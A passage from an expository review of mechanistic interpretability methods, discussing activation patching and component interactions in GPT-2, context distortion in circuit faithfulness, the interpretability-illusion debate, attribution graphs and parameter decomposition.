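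Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the nine detecting heads with each of the four heads that pass their information to the name movers. All 36 interactions were negative, so each head in a pair matters less once the other is removed.

The backups were less uniform. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, while another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues look for this kind of growth to find backups.

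The sign of a cross-interaction can mislead when one of the heads lowers the correct name's score. The two heads that do this depend on one of the heads that steer the name movers. Removing that steering head roughly halves their effect, from 1.25 to 0.62 logits for one and from 0.83 to 0.41 for the other. Yet their cross-interactions with the steering heads are positive, as they would be for substitutes.

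The largest interaction is between the circuit and the other heads. Removing the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit therefore raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is present and lower it by 1.08 when it is absent. No single number describes their contribution, and adding the two groups' separate effects would overstate the effect of removing all the heads.

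### What patching one place at a time cannot detect

A negative cross-interaction does not distinguish a product from a chain, because both produce one. Suppose $b$ copies $a$ and the output copies $b$. Removing $a$, removing $b$ and removing both each lower the output by 1, as in the product case.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* why patching one place at a time can fail to separate such hypotheses. Let $b$ copy $a$ in both networks, but let the output be $b$ in one and $a \times b$ in the other:

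| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | Output if $y = b$ | Output if $y = a \times b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the clean run alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set $a$ to 0 and let $b$ respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $b$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set $a$ to 0 and hold $b$ at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the last experiment distinguishes the two networks, and it controls two components at once. Setting $a$ to an intermediate value, such as one half, would also distinguish them. But patching one component at a time, at any value, cannot distinguish $y = b$ from $y = b + (a - 1)(b - a)$. The added term is zero when $a$ has its clean value of 1, as it does when only $b$ is patched, and when $b$ responds normally to $a$, as it does when only $a$ is patched.

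Such blind spots grow with the number of components. If the candidate explanations for two components are cubic formulas in two variables, each formula has 10 coefficients. Patching one component at a time moves the network along two lines, one for each component, and the results fix only 7 of the coefficients, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, each formula has 56 coefficients and single patches fix 16, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

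These figures assume that each component responds linearly to the ones before it. Nonlinear responses can hide fewer interactions. Kadu and colleagues prove that an idealised normalization step can hide only terms of degree five or higher, and that an idealised softmax, the function that sets attention weights, hides none.

Real networks aren't exactly linear, which helps single patches detect interactions. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models, single patches could always detect any cubic formula at least slightly. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction that the connection would tend to hide was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues patched both places together. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and it measures how well an experiment could detect an interaction, not whether the network has one.

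To measure an actual interaction, they ran the two experiments that researchers usually leave out. With primes for replacement values, the test is

$$T = \big[Y(a', b') - Y(a', b)\big] - \big[Y(a, b') - Y(a, b)\big]$$

The second bracket is the ordinary effect of patching $b$. The first is the effect of the same patch after $a$ has changed, and measuring it takes one run with $b$ held at its clean value and another with $b$ replaced. If $T$ is zero, patching $b$ has the same effect whether or not $a$ has changed. In the table, $T$ is 0 for the chain and 1 for the product.

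Kadu and colleagues applied the test to GPT-2, with the four heads that steer the name movers as $a$ and the three name movers as $b$. In the typical run, changing the steering head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its limits on the size of the change. A planned comparison with unrelated heads failed because most of those heads' interactions were too small to distinguish from rounding error, so Kadu and colleagues still call the whole result exploratory.

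The steering heads mainly influence where the name mover attends. The test excludes this influence because it fixes what the name mover writes, so this result doesn't mean that the steering heads and name movers work independently. The two heads' outputs combine almost by simple addition on the way to the logits, but the heads interact earlier, inside the name mover, where attention multiplies the information it copies. Combining interventions can therefore show where components interact as well as whether they do.

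A cubic formula fitted to single patches predicted $T$ with a typical error of 7.45 logits, while guessing zero gave an error of 0.01.

Researchers can also search for sets of components directly. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, 2026) looked for the attention heads that make Pythia-410M respond to how often two symbols occur in a prompt. Their search adds one head at a time and scores the whole set by how much of the response ablating it removes and how well patching it reproduces the response. Using both scores makes sense because ablation reveals a single component when the components' contributions are multiplied, while patching reveals one when the output is the largest contribution.

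The search selected from 1 to 12 heads, depending on the order of the symbols. In the hardest case, 12 heads accounted for only 65.5% of the response. The search starts by discarding the half of the heads whose direct effect on the answer scores is smallest, so it may miss heads that affect the answer only through other heads.

### A task spread across many positions

The components that produce a behaviour together can also be spread across positions in the text. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) studied in-context learning, where a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They gave the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a task followed by a new input. The tasks included putting a word in capitals and writing a word twice.

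From layer 4 onwards, a simple classifier could always identify which of eight tasks the examples illustrated, using only the activity at the last token of the last example. But replacing that activity with the average from another task never made the model switch tasks, at any layer. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activity at every token of the examples in layer 8, the model capitalised the word on 96% of prompts whose examples showed doubling. Replacing it only at the examples' outputs switched the task 94% of the time, and replacing it only at their inputs never did.

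The 96% comes from one favourable pair of tasks. Across all 56 pairs the average was 16.7%. Only seven pairs reached 50%, and most of those combined tasks whose answers have a similar format. The experiment shows that the examples' outputs can carry a task between some prompts, but not that models store every task this way.

On three pairs that transferred well, Cheng and Zhang varied how many output tokens they replaced:

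| Output tokens replaced | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | All (about 19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model switched tasks | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 90% |

The paper concludes that each position contributes necessary information. That is hard to reconcile with another of its results, that adding noise to the last token of the last example didn't affect the model's normal performance. Voting would explain both results. Suppose each of the 19 tokens casts one vote for its task, and the rest of the prompt adds six votes for the original task. Changing up to 12 votes makes no difference, but changing 13 or more switches the task.

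In such a vote, the contributions add up, and the sharp jump comes from comparing the total with a threshold. The table therefore can't show whether the tokens' contributions add or multiply. Measuring the logits as more tokens are replaced would help, because the logits should shift steadily if the contributions add and barely move until the end if they multiply.

Cheng and Zhang also found that noise at the first token of the new input made many answers wrong. That token is part of the word the model has to transform, so damaging it would cause errors even if it carried no information about the task. They also did not patch the prompt's last token by itself, where the model makes its prediction, so a single position might still be enough.

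Someone who tested each output token separately would have excluded all of them from the mechanism, even though replacing them together changed the task.

### When a shared behaviour still has separable parts

Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, offers a way to decide when we can treat parts separately. A property of a whole is a mere aggregate of its parts' properties if it meets four conditions:

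- rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for similar ones, leaves it unchanged;
- adding or removing parts changes it only in amount;
- taking the whole apart and regrouping the parts leaves it unchanged;
- the parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions, but volume does not, because salt and water take up less room once the salt has dissolved. The score in the earlier network is an aggregate, since its components add 3, 2, 2 and 1, so we can say exactly how much each one contributed. Whether the answer is right depends on whether the score passes a threshold, so correctness is not an aggregate.

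A property can be an aggregate even when its components' effects multiply. Amplifiers connected in a row each multiply the signal, but Wimsatt counts their total amplification as an aggregate because the quantity of interest is the exponent, and exponents add, as decibels do. Whether components interact can therefore depend on the scale a researcher uses. Two heads that each add 2 to the logit difference don't interact on that scale, but they do interact on the odds scale, where each multiplies the odds of the right name by about 7.4. Changing the scale can't remove the interaction from the original product case, where the output is 0 in three of the four states and 1 in the fourth.

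Wimsatt also warns that researchers often make a system behave almost like an aggregate under special conditions and then forget the conditions. Closely matched prompts can create such conditions. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, the heads' interactions nearly vanish on average. Ranking by removal then leaves out four heads that it includes when the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names.

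Organised systems can still have separable parts. Wimsatt borrows the biologist Richard Levins's idea of a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, where the arrangement matters but engineers can learn everything about each part by studying it alone. The product network is like this because $a$ supplies one factor whatever $b$ does, so its parts are separable even though their contributions are not. In what Levins calls an evolved system, the parts developed together and it may be hard to say what they are. Training also develops a network's parts together, so we can't assume that they are separable.

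This bears on localisation, the strategy of assigning functions to parts. Bechtel and Richardson examine this strategy and its failures in *Discovering Complexity*. Localisation assumes that a system is nearly decomposable. According to *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, this means that the properties of a subsystem's components depend more on interactions within that subsystem than on interactions between subsystems.

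Researchers therefore need not give up localisation just because components act jointly. GPT-2's name movers and the heads that steer them have different roles, which researchers can describe separately even though the result depends on both. When interventions on single components fail to locate a behaviour, interventions on a larger unit may succeed. Cheng and Zhang's results are evidence against locating a task in one token of the examples, but they are compatible with locating it in the examples' outputs as a group.

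The boundary around the 26-head circuit is more doubtful. The circuit's cross-interaction with the other heads is −2.52, larger in magnitude than the 1.44 that those heads contribute when the circuit is intact. A researcher could redraw the boundary to reduce the interaction. Researchers should drop localisation if every boundary short of the whole network leaves interactions as large as the effects, and if we cannot describe what any part does without specifying what the others are doing.

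Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation that doesn't localise functions in particular components can still be mechanistic. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero define mechanistic explanation by localisation and decomposition. They argue that some explanations in neuroscience use neither, so philosophers must either stretch the definition or accept that these explanations are not mechanistic. On the more permissive view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mechanism's components can be spread out, and localisation is only a useful starting assumption.

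*Getting over Atomism* proposes a middle position, in which a part has a function only in a given context and an explanation must include the principles that determine which function it has. This view fits the 118 heads outside GPT-2's circuit better than a fixed label would, because they support the right name while the circuit is working and oppose it when the circuit is removed. An adequate account of these heads would have to explain that change.

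## Whether an altered network still runs the same mechanism

An adult male zebra finch sings much the same courtship song every time. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected a drug into five finches to silence a brain region called Nif. Nif excites another region, HVC, which controls the song's timing. The birds soon sang again, but their songs resembled a young bird's babbling, which suggests that Nif helps to generate the song. Yet when the researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, the song was close to normal by the time the birds resumed singing two days later.

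Practice can't explain the recovery, because the birds had not sung in between. To see what happened in the meantime, the researchers managed to record from HVC in four birds while destroying Nif on one side of the brain. HVC's resting activity dropped at once and some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the songs and HVC's activity during singing returned to their old form within about three days. A simulation represented HVC as a chain of neurons, each exciting the next. Without Nif's input, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold and the chain often stalled, until the neurons adjusted their thresholds.

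The drug experiment was a valid intervention by Woodward's conditions, since HVC lies on the path from Nif to the song. It correctly showed that the song depended on Nif at that moment, but it would be a mistake to infer that Nif stores or computes part of the song. Otchy and colleagues call a region "permissive" if its activity allows another region to work without supplying information that the behaviour needs, and "instructive" if it does supply that information. Some disturbances of a permissive input leave the behaviour intact. According to *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, 200-millisecond light pulses on Nif's connections to HVC did not disrupt the song in four birds.

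Hu and colleagues compare the finches with self-repair in language models. Self-repair makes a component look less important than it was, whereas a disturbance downstream, as in the finches, can make it look more important. A language model with fixed weights also has no equivalent of the finches' second day, so researchers see only the immediate effect. Replacing a component's activity with its average instead of zero is a partial remedy. The neurons that Yavuz set to zero for questions about capital cities seem permissive, since the answer depended on their being active but apparently not on any information specific to the question.

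### Isolating a circuit replaces its surroundings

Ablating one of GPT-2's heads leaves most of the others with nearly their usual inputs. Testing whether a circuit can do the task by itself is much more disruptive, because the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit. For one version of the indirect-object circuit, which has 963 edges, the test would replace about 97% of the connections in a graph as detailed as the one Chen and colleagues used.

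An invented neuron shows why this matters more when many components share the work. Let its output be

$$n = \max(0,\; s + b - 1)$$

where $s$ is a signal that is 1 when the answer should be "Mary" and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the total of 100 small contributions of 0.01 each. In the intact network $b$ is 1, so $n$ equals $s$. Removing any one of the small contributions lowers $n$ by at most 0.01, so a search for important components would leave them all out of the circuit. But if the researcher then sets everything outside the circuit to zero, $b$ is 0 and the neuron never fires. A rival circuit that uses a weak shortcut, with an output of $0.3s$, would now look better, although the neuron carries the full signal in the intact network. Replacing $b$ with its value on another prompt would keep it at 1 and reverse the verdict.

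Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, call this change in a circuit's surroundings "context distortion". They tested whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit when a better one is available. They used four tasks with published circuits, three of them in GPT-2 small, and ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small semi-synthetic transformers whose circuits are known.

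Geng and colleagues gave each circuit two scores:

- **Faithfulness** is how closely the circuit's probabilities match the full network's on 100 prompts, with the signals outside the circuit replaced by activity from other prompts (resampling), by averages or by zeros.
- **Held-out behaviour** is how often the circuit gives the full network's answer on 100 different prompts, always with resampling. (For one task, Greater-Than, it is how often the circuit completes a span of years with a later year than the first.)

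A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score has worse held-out behaviour. Every comparison is between circuits of the same size, so a circuit can't rank higher just by keeping more of the network.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made rivals to each published circuit by replacing some of its components with others, rather than by searching for circuits. They replaced as few as one component and as many as three quarters of them. The table gives the share of pairs of these edited circuits that faithfulness misranked.

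| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros | Mean loss when zeros misrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% | 15.0 points |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% | 25.5 points |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% | 5.5 points |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% | 25.5 points |

On the Greater-Than task, replacing signals from outside the circuit with zeros made faithfulness slightly worse than chance at ranking pairs of circuits, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were much worse than the ones it ranked lower. On the indirect-object task, however, using averages misranked more pairs than using zeros.

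Geng and colleagues then compared circuits found by four automatic discovery methods. On the four published tasks, faithfulness with resampling misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. But the average loss in these pairs was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, or one or two prompts in a hundred, so some of the misrankings may be due to chance.

To test whether the surroundings were responsible, they selected 100 misranked pairs whose circuits differed by at least half a point. They kept the circuits fixed and restored some of the signals that the intact network would have supplied. In 96 of the pairs, some choice of restored signals made the better circuit score higher on faithfulness, and the same choice worked on the held-out prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

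The result of 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it seems, because up to 50 random choices were tried for each pair. If two circuits have similar scores, almost any change to their surroundings may reverse their order, and 50 attempts give many chances for that to happen. Success on held-out prompts shows that a particular restoration works reliably, but not that normal signals in general favour the better circuit. It would help to know how often the same search can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one.

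### A yardstick that is also an intervention

Held-out behaviour is also measured with most of the network replaced, in this case by resampling. When faithfulness uses resampling too, both scores replace the rest of the network in the same kind of way, so the misranking of 13.2% to 24.4% doesn't by itself show that the replacement is the cause. The scores can disagree because one compares probabilities and the other compares answers. When faithfulness uses zeros, a reversal shows that zeros and resampling rank the circuits differently, but not which ranking is right for the intact network.

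No measure of a circuit could avoid the problem entirely. In the intact network, the rest of the network runs alongside any proposed circuit, so the output is the same whichever circuit is proposed. A circuit has its own output only after we replace the rest of the network with something else.

InterpBench's correct circuits are known, so it provides evidence against zeros that doesn't rest on the resampling standard alone. With resampling, these circuits matched the full network's answers at least 97% of the time, which supports using resampling as the standard there. On one task, the known circuit scored 99.9%. When the researchers used zeros to compare it with edited rivals, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 71.7% of comparisons, by an average of 61 points in those cases.

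The case against resampling is weaker. On the Python documentation task, the published circuit agreed with the full network only 34% of the time, so either the circuit describes the network poorly or resampling disrupts it too. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as the network without using the same mechanism.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued about a similar problem with patches that change only one direction in a layer's activity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that such a patch can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

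Their example is a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input. For an input $x$ the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected because nothing reads it. The second is dormant because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed. Suppose the network is running on the input 1 and a researcher patches in activity from a run on the input 5:

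| What the researcher changes | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0), with the second unit held at 0 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1, 0) gives the same output as patching the third unit, which really carries the input. The first unit supplies the difference between the two runs, and moving along the diagonal transfers half of that difference to the dormant unit, whose weight of 2 then makes up the full amount. (The parasite features described earlier also depend on a disconnected part, but they attach it to a direction that the network is already using.)

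Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had come in the other order. In the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, patching one direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the logit difference. When they patched only the part of the direction that affects the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect is little evidence of what the model learned.

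Patching a direction in the residual stream had an effect that a similar trimming reduced much less. Patching removed 140.7% of the logit difference before the trimming, so the model tended to prefer the wrong name, and 127.5% afterwards.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They applied the trimming test to the three-unit network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. Part of that direction lies along (0, −1, 2), which doesn't affect the output because its two contributions cancel. With that part trimmed away, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction as well as the wrong one.

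Wu and colleagues also thought the GPT-2 result was weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the logit difference is large for a single component, because three such components together would change the answer.

The reply is convincing about the trimming test, but it does not refute the diagnosis of the diagonal patch. That patch works only by changing a unit whose value is the same on every input, as the last row of the table shows. Wu and colleagues maintain that interchange interventions stay, by construction, within the activity that inputs can produce. The three-unit network is a counterexample. Every input gives its first and third units equal values, so even the correct patch, (1, 0, 5), combines values from real runs into a state that no input could produce.

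Makelov and colleagues concede that nobody has a definition of the true explanation that would settle the matter. The MLP might contain two active directions whose effects cancel. In the three-unit network, for instance, patching along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4 and patching along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4. They think such cancellation is unlikely to be common in real models, because their argument implies that almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

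### How common the problem turned out to be

Grant and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push a network's activity outside its natural distribution. They distinguish harmless departures, which do not affect later computation, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. In the table, (1, 0, 5) is harmless because nothing reads the first unit, while (3, 2, 1) is pernicious. Training the intervention to stay close to natural activity reduced both kinds, but they tested this only in simple settings and found no general way to tell the two apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that telling them apart is difficult because nobody knows beforehand which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

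Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' activity, $w$ the sensitivity of the output to each part of that activity, and $d$ a direction of length one. For small changes,

$$\text{effect of patching } d \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad \text{effect of patching everything} \approx w \cdot \Delta$$

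The effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole patch. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back. The largest possible effect belongs to the direction halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$, and equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \Delta \rVert\big)$$

In the three-unit network, $w$ is (0, 2, 1) and $\Delta$ is (4, 0, 4), so patching all three units raises the output by 4. Patching only the best single direction raises it by about 8.3, to 9.3, although neither input gives an output above 5. A search that rewards larger effects would choose this direction.

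Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search with its usual training objective does something similar in real models. Across six small language models, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state, with or without another part of the sentence, had no detectable positive effect. Most of those changes were small. When they trained the search to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared. Much of the excess came from directions that made later heads attend more to the patched position. Holding attention at its original pattern removed 58% of the excess but only about 10% of the effect of patching the whole state.

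These results support the warning from Makelov and colleagues that a successful patch can reflect the search more than the network. But the size of an effect can't show whether a direction is the right one. The diagonal patch in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as patching everything, so comparing the two would not flag it. The same comparison would flag the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, because patching that direction removes more of the logit difference than patching the whole residual stream, which removes 123.6%.

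### Staying within natural values

An interventionist can answer much of this by intervening only with values that occur naturally in the network. This fits Woodward's account, in which a causal relationship need only hold within some range of interventions. Zeroing a component that is never near zero can fall outside that range, as the largest doses in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments did.

Giving each component a natural value does not guarantee that the network still runs the same mechanism. Resampling uses only activity from real prompts, yet half of the misrankings that Geng and colleagues selected came from resampling. A signal that is normal on one prompt may disrupt a component that is processing another. Even patching the whole state at a few positions mixes two runs. In one Pythia model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that such a patch changed the output about 20% more than replacing the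 entire prompt did.

Researchers can be sure that a combination of activations is natural only if they replace a complete layer, at every position, with its activations from another prompt. But the model then gives exactly the output it would have given on that other prompt, whatever its mechanism, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the parts of that layer divide the work. To separate two things that always vary together, researchers have to create a combination that never occurs naturally. This limits how far they can meet Woodward's requirement of independent change using only natural states.

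A more workable rule allows unnatural combinations as long as every component that receives them stays within its normal range. Patching the third unit passes, because the output unit receives a sum of 5, as it would on the input 5, and the dormant unit stays at zero. The diagonal patch fails because it moves the dormant unit to 2. Silencing Nif also fails, because it changes HVC's activity in a way that normal singing does not. In a neural network, researchers can check the rule by recording every later component during the patched run. If a component leaves its normal range, they can hold it at its natural value and see whether the effect survives.

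This rule still depends on what counts as a component. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the three-unit network's axes can make the diagonal the unit that carries the input, with one of the other two units disconnected and the other dormant. They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix an MLP's activity with the residual stream, and that different kinds of component do different jobs in a transformer. That is a good reason to prefer the usual components, but it comes from what researchers have learned about transformers, not from the patching experiment.

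The restriction also hides some dependencies. In the neuron with 100 small background contributions, $b$ is 1 on every prompt, so setting it to a natural value never changes the output. Interventions within the natural range can show that $s$ carries the difference between "Mary" and "John", but not that the neuron can't fire without the background. Only an unnatural intervention, such as setting $b$ to zero, can show that, and it does so by stopping the neuron from working.

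## What the weights add to interventions

The equation for the neuron with 100 background contributions already shows that it can't fire without them, so no experiment is needed. GPT-2's code and weights likewise contain every rule it used to compute "Mary" from the prompt, so it is fair to ask why researchers intervene at all.

### Why a complete trace explains so little

A list of every multiplication and addition that GPT-2 small performs on the sentence about John and Mary would have more than two billion entries. It would literally be a generative explanation, since it would give every step in order. But nobody could learn from it why GPT-2 small usually gets such sentences right, because it would not mark which steps concern names, and it would look much the same if the model had simply memorised this sentence.

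An account can also reproduce a network's outputs without describing the network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical account with a separate set of weights for each training example, chosen to give the network's output on that example and switched on only for it. This account matches the network on every training example, but it is a lookup table. Someone could build it without looking inside the network, and it predicts nothing about new examples.

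A good explanation would be complete and intelligible, and it would describe this network rather than a substitute that gives the same answers. A full trace of the network's computation meets every requirement except intelligibility. Researchers who start from the weights usually try to make their explanations intelligible by looking for a sparse description, in which only a few parts or connections matter at a time. Such a description can make a behaviour that many components share look simpler than it is.

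### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method that researchers at Anthropic use to trace contributions through a language model:

1. They train a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the model's MLPs. It has millions of features, of which few are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
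2. They put these features in place of the MLPs, which gives a replacement model.
3. For a particular prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. Wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, they add a correction.
4. Each feature's input is now a simple sum. The contribution of one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between them.
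5. They draw these contributions as a graph and remove the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku contains parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and another determines its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The paths combine to give 95, so the method can capture a behaviour that several components share.

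The corrections guarantee that the graph's output matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the graph describes the original. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the replacement model without corrections or frozen attention, the best version for an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on about 50% of test prompts. In one example graph with corrections, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt. The rest came from corrections, which the graph does not explain.

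Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer changed as the graph predicted. When they suppressed the "ends in 6" features in Haiku, it answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to 9. Suppressing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, although by the same reasoning it should have given 92. More generally, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later.

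These tests were also fairly lenient. The researchers froze attention in the original model too, and they usually reported the range of layers where a change had the largest effect. In the case studies, they often set features to the negative of their normal activity, which no input could produce because the features never go below zero.

A transcoder can reproduce every value correctly and still get the steps wrong. In the earlier chain, $b$ copies $a$ and the output copies $b$. A single feature that reads $a$ and writes to both $b$ and the output gives the right values. Training tends to favour this because the penalty on activity is usually lower for one active feature than for two. But setting $b$ to zero lowers the output in the original network and not in the replacement. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of error in a small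 logical network whose true circuit is known, where the transcoder rewrites a deep chain of steps as a sum of shallow ones.

Because attention is frozen, the graphs can show that information moved between words but not why the model moved it. This gap matters particularly for shared behaviours. For the indirect-object task, a graph could include the copying of "Mary" but would miss the heads that shift the name movers' attention away from "John".

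The graphs also include only active features by default. In the earlier example where component $a$ switches off a suppressor, the graph would show what $b$ wrote to the answer but leave out both $a$ and the suppressor. In a real case of this, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found it by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they again needed to know what would have happened otherwise.

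Tracing the model's own neurons would make substitute features unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits through the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found, by their own measures, that transcoder features were clearly better than neurons, so it isn't settled how much researchers would lose by using neurons instead.

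### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and divides its weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues developed two versions in 2025, mainly on toy models. The 2026 version works on a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters:

1. The researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. A remainder makes up any difference, so the pieces always add up to the original weights.
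2. A second network learns to give each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each position in a text.
3. The researchers run the model with each piece at some strength between $g$ and 1, and penalise any change in the output. A piece with an importance of 0 can therefore have any strength from nothing to full. Some strengths are random, and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
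4. Further penalties favour low importance and discourage pieces that are important on many inputs, so that unrelated functions end up in separate pieces.

In symbols, the decomposition of a matrix is

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

where $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads, $u_c$ is the direction it writes, and $\Delta$ is the remainder. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) develops the same idea, treating each piece as a mechanism with an input, an output and a condition for being active.

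This method already includes interventions, because a piece counts as unused only if the researchers can weaken or remove it, in any combination with other unused pieces, without changing the output. This requirement rules out the lookup table, since switching on the weights for other examples would change the output. It also detects contributions that cancel. If one piece adds 4 to a wrong answer's score and another subtracts 4, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only the second raises it by 4, so both pieces count as used.

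Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 pieces in use across the model, with an average of 205 important at each position. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the continuation of "The princess lost", and they searched for the pieces that produce this prediction. A search that simply removed all the other pieces needed only six, while the search with an adversary kept 150.

| Pieces kept | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Others at adversarial strengths |
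|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six pieces carry the princess's gender forward, and others respond to the verb "lost" by promoting a pronoun. Together they predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does, which is a reason to be suspicious of this appealing explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six can produce "her" but can't suppress the other pathways that favour different words. Much of the model's work on this sentence is suppressing those pathways, and an ordinary sufficiency test misses this because it removes the suppression along with the pathways being suppressed.

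Parameter decomposition also captures behaviour that is spread across attention heads. A head calculates where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece, both spread over several heads, together direct attention to recent words. Ablating that query piece sharply reduced attention to recent words, while ablating most others had little effect. Treating each head as a separate component would have split this one operation among several heads.

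Two pieces can also substitute for each other. If the output is $\max(a, b)$ and both inputs are 1, either one passes the test as the only important piece, because varying the other between 0 and 1 never changes the output. Preferring few important pieces therefore means dropping one of them, although nothing in the run distinguishes them. A similar problem can affect the search for "her", which required only a high probability on that word. All 150 pieces probably matter, but others may have added to a score that was already high enough.

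The method's account of the model is also incomplete. With unimportant pieces set to random strengths, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. With those pieces removed, its performance fell to the level the original had reached after 8% to 12%. A longer adversarial search changes the model's predictions much more. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and found that it was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320.

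They don't think a decomposition should have to withstand every attack, because a strong adversary can exploit faint interference from parts that hardly matter. That is reasonable, but it makes the list of important parts depend on how hard the adversary searches. The adversary also looks for the same unnatural combinations that make other ablations hard to interpret.

### Whether the weights determine their own parts

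Having the weights does not settle how to divide them. If a matrix $W$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, then for any reversible matrix $R$,

$$W = AB = (AR)(R^{-1}B)$$

The two products contain different intermediate units but give the same output on every input, so no experiment on $W$ as a whole could distinguish them.

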